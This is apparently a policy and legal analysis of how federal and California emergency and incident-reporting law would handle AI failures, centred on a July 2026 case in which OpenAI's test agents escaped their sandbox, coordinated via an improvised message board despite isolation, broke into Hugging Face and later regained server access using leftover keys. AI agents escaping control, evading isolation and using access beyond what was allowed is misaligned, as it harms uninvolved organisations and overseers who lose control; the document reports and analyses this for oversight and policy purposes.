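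An agent that does damage with access it was meant to have is harder to classify. Suppose a county gives an agent the password to its benefits database so that it can update addresses, and the agent deletes the records. The better view is that permission to update addresses does not authorize deleting records. In any case, the deletion probably violated the county's security policies, which would satisfy the second alternative.

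PPD-41 assigns the FBI to pursue the attacker, but an AI agent that causes an incident may be running on a cooperative company's own servers. The quickest remedy would then be for the company to shut it down. Neither the directive nor the 2021 law gives anyone a new power to make the company do so.

A faulty model update that takes a service offline clearly jeopardizes the service's availability, so the question is whether it does so "without lawful authority." On one reading, the company had authority because the customer agreed to receive updates. On the other, the harm was unauthorized because the customer never agreed to a crash. The second reading fits the grammar slightly better, because "without lawful authority" describes the jeopardizing and not the sending of the file. The phrase would also still have an effect under that reading, since it would exclude planned maintenance or a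 seizure under a court order.

The law's purpose favors the first reading. The Senate's report describes the fund as support for recovery from "significant cyber attacks and breaches," and an honest mistake is not an attack or a breach. A Secretary who wanted to help could probably adopt the broader reading without much risk of a lawsuit, because few people would go to court to stop hospitals from getting technicians. If the company had skipped a required security check, the second alternative might apply, which would settle the question of authority.

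An update can also leave the service running but make its answers worse. A model that starts rejecting valid benefit claims is still available, and nobody has stolen any data. If it overwrites correct records with wrong ones, it damages their integrity, which the statute defines as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction." If it only makes bad new decisions, it is hard to see what information it has modified, though the harm to the people whose claims it rejects is the same.

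**Harmful advice at scale.** Suppose a popular chatbot tells many people to take a dangerous dose of a common medicine. The computers are working, the data is safe and the company has every right to run its product. This is not an incident under the first alternative unless someone compromised the model's integrity by tampering with it. The second alternative is wider, since it covers any "violation of law," and the advice might break a consumer protection statute. But a reading that broad would also turn ordinary fraud into a cyber incident, and the definition belongs to a chapter about information security. A person who tricks a chatbot into helping with a poisoning fits the wording better, because that would violate the company's acceptable use policy.

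The table gives the most likely result for each event, assuming that the harm is serious enough to be significant.

| Event | Covered by PPD-41? | Covered by the 2021 law? | What the fund could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into other organizations | Yes | Yes | Remove the intruder, repair or replace systems |
| Faulty update stops a service | Yes | Arguable | Pay for technicians and replacement systems |
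| Faulty update makes a working model decide badly | Only if it damages records or systems | Only if it damages records or systems | Help restore damaged records |
| Model gives dangerous advice | No, unless someone tampered with it | Probably not, unless someone tampered with it | Very little |

Even if the law clearly covered dangerous advice, this fund would help little, because it pays for network protection and the people harmed would need doctors and a public warning.

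CISA's priorities are also moving away from failures without an attacker. Its strategy of 26 October 2026 calls for "deprioritizing" "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches," according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. The strategy concentrates on removing adversaries from critical infrastructure, but it also directs resources toward systems whose failure would do the most damage, so a faulty update to a hospital network could still get attention. Even so, an agency organized around hostile governments may be slower to treat a vendor's mistake as its responsibility.

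### What is left for the states

States have no formal part in the Secretary's decision. A governor can informally ask for a declaration, but the law provides no request process, no deadline for an answer and no appeal. The Secretary can act without waiting for governors' requests, which is an advantage when a failure hits every state at once.

After a declaration, the law directs CISA to coordinate with state, local and tribal emergency management agencies, and states can receive technical help and grants. Under PPD-41, states may join a coordination group if the incident calls for it, but they are not guaranteed a place. Defense Daily's *Governors Release State-Federal Plan For Cyber Crisis Response* describes an older joint plan by ten governors and the secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense, with principles for sharing information and coordinating the response. In its new strategy,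 CISA also promises to build up its ten regional offices and equip its advisers to help communities.

The bottom-up model still works for cyber incidents that stay within one state. In July 2019, Louisiana's governor declared an emergency after ransomware hit several school districts, so that state technicians and the National Guard could help them. The victims were few and close together, and the state had specialists available.

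In a national failure, a governor might get more from the Stafford Act than from the cyber law. The Stafford Act's definition of an emergency has no condition about lawful authority, so a faulty update could qualify even if it was not an incident under the cyber law. The two declarations could run together, since the cyber fund is supposed to add to other federal money. FEMA could reimburse a county for the staff who took 911 calls on paper while CISA sent technicians to repair the dispatch system. Two officials would have to make separate decisions under different tests, and only the President's declaration would normally start with a governor's request.

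## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts the leading public collection of AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes it as the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organization's systems from start to finish on their own. No city, county or governor is known to have helped with the response. Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out, and OpenAI's staff began shutting them down a week later.

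OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computers. It had switched off their usual safeguards and blocked their direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages, used it to get online, and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to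 look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the following week, when OpenAI still hadn't connected it to its own agents. Most of what is known about the response therefore comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### Who knew what, and when

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

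| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent uses an exposed Hugging Face access token to look for a file |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity, and OpenAI's on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a software server offline after finding signs of a takeover |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the internet |
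| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

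On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had carried out many thousands of separate actions in the attack, but not which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a possible victim, contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack.

The two companies worked out the connection between the attack and OpenAI on 20 July. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. No outside body is known to have had both companies' findings.

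Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* gives an earlier date, citing two people who told Reuters that OpenAI realized its agent was the source on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. But The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which also carries Reuters' reporting, cites Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people who said the companies first discussed the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in that report but would not identify them. The attack was already over by both dates. The later one is more convincing because the matching credentials explain how OpenAI found out, although that explanation comes from OpenAI, which has the most to answer for.

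### No obvious town or county

The bottom-up model starts with a town or county, and it is hard to say which one that would have been. Hugging Face is based in New York, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Both used commercial cloud servers, which may be far from their offices. Police in either city could have opened a case, since breaking into computers is a crime under state as well as federal law. Hugging Face wrote that it had reported the incident to unnamed "law enforcement agencies", which may have included local police. Neither company mentions local officials in describing its response.

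A city emergency manager would have had little to do in any case, because no one needed shelter or medical care and no public service stopped. The agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and according to OpenAI they also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was also the first to respond. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced stolen credentials and advised users to change their access tokens. They also brought in outside forensic specialists, a private version of mutual aid. The attack ran over a weekend, and one of the improvements the company announced afterward was that a serious alert would reach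 a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that this had not always been the case.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker planning one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on the company's own computers, and finished in hours what Hugging Face said would usually take days. Few hospitals or county governments have the staff and hardware to do the same on short notice.

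Private organizations also warned everyone else. By 28 July the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, had compiled a review of the incident with input from Hugging Face and several hundred corporate security chiefs, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The review, announced in the alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance*, included a checklist of steps for that week, month and quarter. State and local governments could use such advice too, but a security nonprofit has no duty to make sure it reaches them.

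### State attorneys general and no governor

No governor is reported to have offered Hugging Face the kind of help that Louisiana's governor gave the state's school districts in 2019. The attack hit one private company, which was coping, so a governor would have had no reason to find that local resources were exhausted.

State officials became involved later, as investigators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and requests from other state attorneys general. Neither company is based in Alabama, but attorneys general can often pursue out-of-state companies that do business with their residents. Many states could therefore claim an interest in the case, and no state clearly had priority. Investigators can use a subpoena to establish what went wrong and whether a company broke the law, but not to contain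 an intrusion.

California, where OpenAI is based, requires large AI developers to report certain incidents to the state's emergency office. In its technical report's account of the initial response, OpenAI lists its lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and the maker of the flawed software, but no government agency at any level. OpenAI may still have notified some agencies, since a technical report need not list every legal notice.

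### What federal agencies did

The FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face reported the attack by 16 July, but the exact date is not public. The FBI's next steps aren't public either, and it declined to comment to Reuters. The FBI's job under PPD-41 is to pursue the attacker, but here the attacker was software running at an American company, and the company identified itself.

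Hugging Face may have had no legal duty to call the FBI. In an interview on 2 August, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the report "kind of like a mandatory disclosure" but named no law (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). The federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure was not yet in force. State breach laws generally apply when personal data has been exposed, and on 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether any customer or partner data was affected. If the report was voluntary, another company might not have made one, and OpenAI would have lacked a clue that helped it recognize what its agents had done.

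The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, concerned that it had apparently failed to detect and stop the attack while it was happening. Neither company mentions CISA in its account, and it is unknown whether the agency offered Hugging Face any help. There is also no public sign that federal agencies formed a coordination group, as they did after the SolarWinds intrusions.

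There is also no sign that anyone used an emergency power. The 2021 cyber law requires declarations to be published promptly, so a secret one is unlikely. The break-in met that law's definition of an incident, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had trouble showing serious harm or a shortage of other resources, because Hugging Face had mostly contained the break-in before announcing it. An emergency declaration under the Stafford Act would have been even less useful, since a technology company could not apply for reimbursement.

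### Stopping the agents

Hugging Face protected its own systems but could not stop OpenAI's agents, which kept running for another week. On 19 July they took control of a group of servers in OpenAI's cloud and created connections that may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet. A different unreleased model, in a separate test run, also regained administrator access to the software server using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

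OpenAI stopped the active tests after the alert of 19 July. On 20 July it blocked the test completely and removed the software server from the research environment. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the unreleased family of models was shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. On 29 July, sixteen days after the attack ended, it found and shut down one more version.

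No official is known to have ordered any of this. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it was briefing its own Safety and Security Committee on the new controls and their effects, and that it had accepted that they would slow its research. The company chose to act, and it had strong reasons to, with a possible stock offering ahead and reporters asking questions. But if it had decided to keep the tests running, no agency had the kind of clear power to overrule it that a Coast Guard officer has after an oil spill.

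On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents that were using the software server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and they let the test continue. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator control of the server, so they took it offline. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server software's maker on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

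### Government websites

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack turned up many smaller incidents elsewhere. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organizations, including governments and universities, about what its models had done during training and testing. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, OpenAI sends notices when a model may have bypassed security controls, impaired an online service or otherwise harmed a website through misbehavior. It generally withholds the names of affected parties that need protection, and they can decide whether to go public.

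Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the models read public information on three federal sites. Two of them, SEC.gov and Investor.gov, are run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the third is the Census Bureau's. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language article based on Associated Press reporting, adds that, according to OpenAI, the agents did not log in to SEC accounts, see anything private or change any data. It also describes a more serious case, in which Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found that agents probably linked to OpenAI had tried a crude attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attack failed, and the department said its checks had found no effect on the site or its databases.

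DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems. OpenAI called most of the activity routine research. Both descriptions can be accurate, because some agents may read public census tables, which is routine, while others attack a website, which is unusual whatever the purpose.

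Transluce also found uncontrolled agents on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and of five state governments (California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York). It could not trace all of that activity to OpenAI. The agents had used the sites for unintended purposes and had sometimes broken the sites' explicit rules.

In these cases the bottom-up model did have a first responder. A state's technology office runs its own websites, can block traffic and can call in the governor's emergency staff if a service fails. But it can respond only if it knows something is wrong. A laboratory studying AI behavior identified the agents, and it is not clear whether any of the five states had noticed them. If several states had separately noticed strange traffic, each would have had only its own logs and could not have seen that the same agents were visiting the other four.

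Notice often came late. The longest delay with known dates was 84 days. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the hack did not appear to have compromised personal information. The date when OpenAI discovered the intrusion is not public.

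People outside OpenAI have sometimes found incidents first. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence said the agents appeared to be looking for a way in, though there was no evidence that they had succeeded. OpenAI had disclosed the theft of one user's credential in August, but the researchers said the probing went further. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

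OpenAI says its review will take months because staff must search huge amounts of log data, and that it is working through the cases in order of severity. That order is reasonable for a company, but it means OpenAI's priorities determine when a government learns that its own systems were affected. PPD-41 generally leaves notification to the affected organization. It does not provide for a company that unknowingly causes an incident and then has to search its records for the victims. It is not publicly known whether any federal office has a complete list of those victims.

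### Was private containment enough?

For Hugging Face itself, the case for leaving the incident to the companies is strong. Hugging Face's staff ended the intrusion within days, before any government could realistically have organized help. The company had money and technicians, the two main things a federal cyber declaration provides. The break-in was already a crime, and private experts sent out advice within about two weeks. A rule that treated every such break-in as an emergency would also waste the attention of understaffed agencies.

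Hugging Face was unusually well prepared, and the agents were after test answers. They copied data and stole credentials but didn't destroy anything on a large scale. A county hospital might not have detected them, and agents with a different goal might have deleted patient records. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites unnamed sources who told Bloomberg that the models carried out the attack in hours, where a human hacker would have needed weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance's timeline is about four days, with most of the activity on the last, but that is still far less time than a governor needs to assess damage and write to the President.

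It also helped the companies that the attacker's operator was willing to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI presenter at a security conference in August predicted that criminals would deliberately use groups of agents like these. Criminals would not call the victim or shut their agents down. Law enforcement would have to find the servers, and many victims would need help during the search. This is a forecast, but the July agents had already done most of what it would require.

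The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence of a gap, because nobody has shown that agents caused them. Within days of the national ground stop, failures also hit JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's internal network, according to L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Officials blamed faulty updates and configuration errors and played down the possibility of a cyberattack. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI was involved indirectly, because it finds security flaws so quickly that organizations have to repair many systems at once. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report, also ties the outages to repairs for flaws that AI had found. If that is right, AI's ability to find security flaws, which let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, can also disrupt services when defenders use it.

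Ma (2026) reports in *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages* that FEMA officials had withdrawn extra cash, and quotes the complaint that "there is no leadership." In the same week, the White House replaced the National Cyber Director, and the President's choice to run CISA was still waiting for Senate confirmation. If agents had launched a nationwide attack that month, two of the government's main cyber posts would have been in transition.

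In July, no office could compare reports from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and no official could order the tests to stop. Neither company needed disaster money, but such an office or official might have made a difference on 27 June or 5 July, when OpenAI's staff already had evidence that agents were misusing the software server. A governor's request would not have provided either one, because at that point no one outside OpenAI had been harmed enough to ask for help.

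## California's emergency office as the place where AI incidents are reported

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required companies that build the most powerful AI models to report certain failures to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. The law isn't limited to harm inside California. No federal law makes AI companies report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), so Cal OES could learn of a nationwide failure before any federal agency does. But SB 53 covers few kinds of failure and doesn't oblige Cal OES to warn anyone.

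### How a disaster agency got the job

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models, and would have clarified their liability for harm. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 53 was the compromise, and it mainly requires companies to disclose information. SB 53's findings praise the principles in Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert panel released that June.

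Cal OES was a late addition to the bill. In July 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) analyzed a version that sent incident reports to the Attorney General and set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In a later version the committee analyzed, the reports went to Cal OES and the death threshold was 50. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

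There were good reasons for the change, whether or not legislators had them in mind. A company might be more candid with an emergency agency than with the Attorney General, who sues companies that break the law. Cal OES also already had a suitable unit, the state cybersecurity center that passed on CrowdStrike's advice during the 2024 outage. The center now hosts the reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and developers and the public can use it confidentially.

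SB 53 covers developers according to the computing power they use, regardless of where they are based or where their models do harm. In practice, the law has broad reach because several of the largest developers, including OpenAI, are in California. It also overrides any recent city or county rule on how these developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco probably couldn't require OpenAI to alert the city's emergency managers. This reverses the bottom-up model, because the state may learn of an incident before any town does.

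### Who must report, and how soon

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every "frontier developer" to report AI incidents to Cal OES. The term covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Only these larger developers face a penalty for failing to report an incident, of up to $1 million per violation.

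Organizations that only use a model have no duty to report. A hospital whose AI system fails could presumably file a report as a member of the public, but Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers.

The report need only give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a short statement, and indicate whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require a list of the people, organizations or states affected, which is what an emergency manager would want to know first.

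A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an authority within 24 hours, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction that suits the incident. This choice helps when the danger is in one place, because the developer can call the people closest to it. But if the danger is in fifty states, a single call to the FBI would probably satisfy the 24-hour rule, and Cal OES might not hear about the incident for another two weeks.

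### Why the July attack may not have counted

The law's definition of a critical safety incident depends partly on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. CalMatters misstates the first threshold as "50 or more deaths," which includes exactly 50 and leaves out serious injuries. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as lost property.

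The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The table lists the events that developers must report and applies each to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

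| Critical safety incident | Harm required | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Some harm, probably above the thresholds | No sign of harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no known injury |
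| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the behavior must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The attack was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the agents had evaded OpenAI's control, so it was the type of conduct the law describes. It would be a strained reading of the law to say that any harm from such conduct, however small, comes from a catastrophic risk that has become real. A risk of more than 50 casualties hasn't become real until they occur, and the thresholds would have very little effect if any harm counted.

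Deception is a better argument for a duty to report. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to elicit deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. The agents also improvised a message board that defeated OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart, but getting past a barrier is not clearly the same as deceiving the company that built it. The developer also judges first whether the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it has reasons to decide that the behavior doesn't.

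The public doesn't know whether OpenAI reported the attack to Cal OES, or whether the office has received any critical incident reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of the reports, with the information anonymized and combined. On 27 October, legislators held an oversight hearing on the results of SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of new bills, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

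The state has learned more by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing of AI agents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 would have required reports only of the cases that involved deception. Bonta sued for unfair competition and public nuisance but made no separate claim for failing to report. This is consistent with most of the incidents falling below the law's threshold, but he may have had other reasons.

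Even with a subpoena, the state has struggled to get details. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

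An ordinary malfunction is even less likely to qualify. Suppose a faulty update made a model used by hospitals in every state miss dangerous drug combinations. More than 50 patients might die, but the model would not have attacked anyone's computers, committed anything like a crime or escaped its developer's control. Someone could call the failure a "loss of control," which the law doesn't define, but a developer that withdrew the update within an hour could reasonably reply that it had been in control throughout.

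### Newsom's order and the recommendations

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to work with Cal OES and outside experts on changes to the law, with a deadline of 16 November. He asked for advice on four:

- placing independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies;
- having independent organizations verify the safety documents that companies file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
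- adding loss-of-control incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, to the events that companies must report.

The order also sped up two new laws on AI auditing. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the state must publish its criteria for independent verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on a registry of auditors by 1 December 2027. The order did not require any company to install a kill switch.

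SB 53's built-in review would not have fixed the reporting gap. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on the day of the deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom announced it two days later. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The recommendations include mandatory standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and authority to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor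 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The recommendations would also widen incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the server takeover that OpenAI detected on 5 July had been reportable, the report would have been due on 20 July under the current deadline, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. With a 48-hour deadline, it would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its tests and the day before the agents reached the internet.

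A shorter reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the problem, because the time is counted from discovery. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about the break-in at their Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, but if it had only just discovered the break-in, it could have met even the 48-hour deadline.

The most far-reaching recommendation would let state officials order a company to halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. CalMatters says the power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system. The order would take effect immediately, and the company could challenge it in court. Cal OES would investigate after each order and update the state's safety guidance.

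None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law."

### Passing a warning to another state

If Cal OES learned that a California company's AI agents had broken into hospitals in Texas, it or the Attorney General could, under SB 53, send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies." The last phrase probably means California's own agencies, since it follows California's Legislature and Governor. The list doesn't include other states, counties, hospitals or foreign governments. Officials don't have to send a report to anyone, and before they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets,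 the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

There is a case for this secrecy, because a report might describe a security flaw that criminals could use before the company repairs it. One of the Legislature's reasons for the secrecy was that disclosure could compromise the response to an incident. But Texas would need only the name of the product, the signs of trouble and advice on what to switch off. SB 53 doesn't clearly forbid Cal OES from sending a short warning with those details, but it doesn't require one.

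Cal OES already has a possible channel for alerting other states. Its cybersecurity center's web page has a section on MS-ISAC, which quickly relayed the federal alert to states and towns during the CrowdStrike outage. The states' mutual aid compact would be less useful, because it is designed for states that ask for help, and Texas might not know it needed help.

New York and Illinois have laws similar to SB 53, according to CalMatters. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act of 2025. Illinois's is SB 315 of 2026, the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A developer covered by all three laws may have to report the same incident three times, but New York and Illinois would not have to rely on California to learn of it. Maryland and Texas, the other two states where Transluce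 found uncontrolled agents on government websites, would have needed a warning from another government, the company or the laboratory itself.

A federal office could warn every state at once, and SB 53 allows for federal reporting rules. If Cal OES finds that a federal rule is at least as strict as California's, it may let developers follow the federal rule instead. That rule would not have to require reports to California, so Cal OES could lose its early warning, and California could depend on the federal government for warnings like every other state.

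### Receiving a report and responding to it

SB 53 requires Cal OES to run the portal, review developers' reports and publish the yearly summary. It doesn't require the office to investigate incidents or let it give orders to developers. If a company reported that its agents were still attacking other organizations, Cal OES could call the company and inform the governor, but the company would decide whether to shut the agents down.

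Cal OES is better placed to manage the consequences of an incident. SB 53 leaves the office's ordinary emergency duties in place, so it could use a report to alert counties and help them keep 911 centers and hospitals running. The state has also been preparing its agencies for attacks that use AI, with a cybersecurity plan that the Governor of California (2026) updated this year.

AI incidents need to be reported quickly. A county that learns on the first morning that a model is giving wrong answers can stop using it and switch to paper before the errors spread through its records. In the CrowdStrike outage, a report after 15 days would have been useless to emergency managers, and even one after 48 hours would have been too late for New Hampshire's 911 operators.

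The proposed shutdown power would take California from receiving reports to responding to incidents for the whole country. Shutting down a dangerous model would protect people in every state, but hospitals and benefit offices that depend on it would lose access. A governor in Ohio might have to deal with the consequences without having had a say in the decision or been warned that California had received a report.

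## A worked scenario of one faulty model update in fifty states

The faulty update in this scenario is fictional, and its costs and deaths are assumptions, but the rules, thresholds and populations are real.

Suppose three kinds of software use the same AI model. Pharmacies use it to turn prescriptions into label instructions, hospitals use it to write up what patients say when they arrive, and benefit offices use it to read applicants' pay records. At 4 a.m. Eastern time on a Tuesday, the provider sends out an update that makes the model sometimes confuse units of time. Some labels tell patients to take a weekly drug every day, which can be fatal with certain arthritis medicines. A hospital records that a man has had chest pain for two weeks when it began two hours ago. A benefit office treats a family's monthly pay as weekly, so the family appears to earn more than four times its real income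 and loses its food benefits.

The computers keep running, and the update damages nothing physical. Nobody has broken into the systems or violated a law. The provider withdraws the update at 5 p.m., thirteen hours after releasing it. In the milder version of the scenario, pharmacists and nurses catch the dangerous mistakes in time. Public hospitals, health departments and benefit offices then spend two weeks checking that day's records by hand.

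### Recognizing one cause behind scattered errors

Local staff see the errors first, as in the bottom-up model, but have no reason to report them. A pharmacist in Ohio corrects a label, a nurse in Oklahoma fixes an intake note, and a caseworker in Maine reverses a refusal. Each assumes the error is an ordinary software mistake.

The problem could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a pharmacy normally catches two software mistakes a day and the update doubles that to four. If ordinary mistakes happen independently, the pharmacy would still catch four or more on about one normal day in seven, so the pharmacist has no cause for alarm. Twenty such pharmacies together would normally catch about forty, give or take six, and on this Tuesday they catch eighty. Anyone who saw the combined count would know that something was wrong. Many counties have twenty pharmacies, which is enough to detect the problem,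 but a county is unlikely to have an office that adds up pharmacies' software mistakes every day, and the errors in hospitals and benefit offices would look like separate problems.

Companies with many customers can see the pattern sooner. In the scenario, a national pharmacy chain notices the increase at about 11 a.m. and stops using the model in its stores. Its software supplier spends three hours ruling out a fault in its own software before calling the provider, which then finds similar complaints from hospitals. Mayors and governors learn the cause from the provider's announcement at 5 p.m. The first step of the sequence has failed, although no local official has done anything wrong. The CrowdStrike outage was easier to recognize because computers crashed, whereas a wrong label looks the same as a correct one.

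Researchers who study crises have written about this difficulty. In *Managing Transboundary Crises* (2010), Chris Ansell, Arjen Boin and Ann Keller describe crises that cross political borders, spread between sectors and have no clear beginning or end. They argue that responding to one takes four capacities:

- scattered organizations have to combine what each of them knows;
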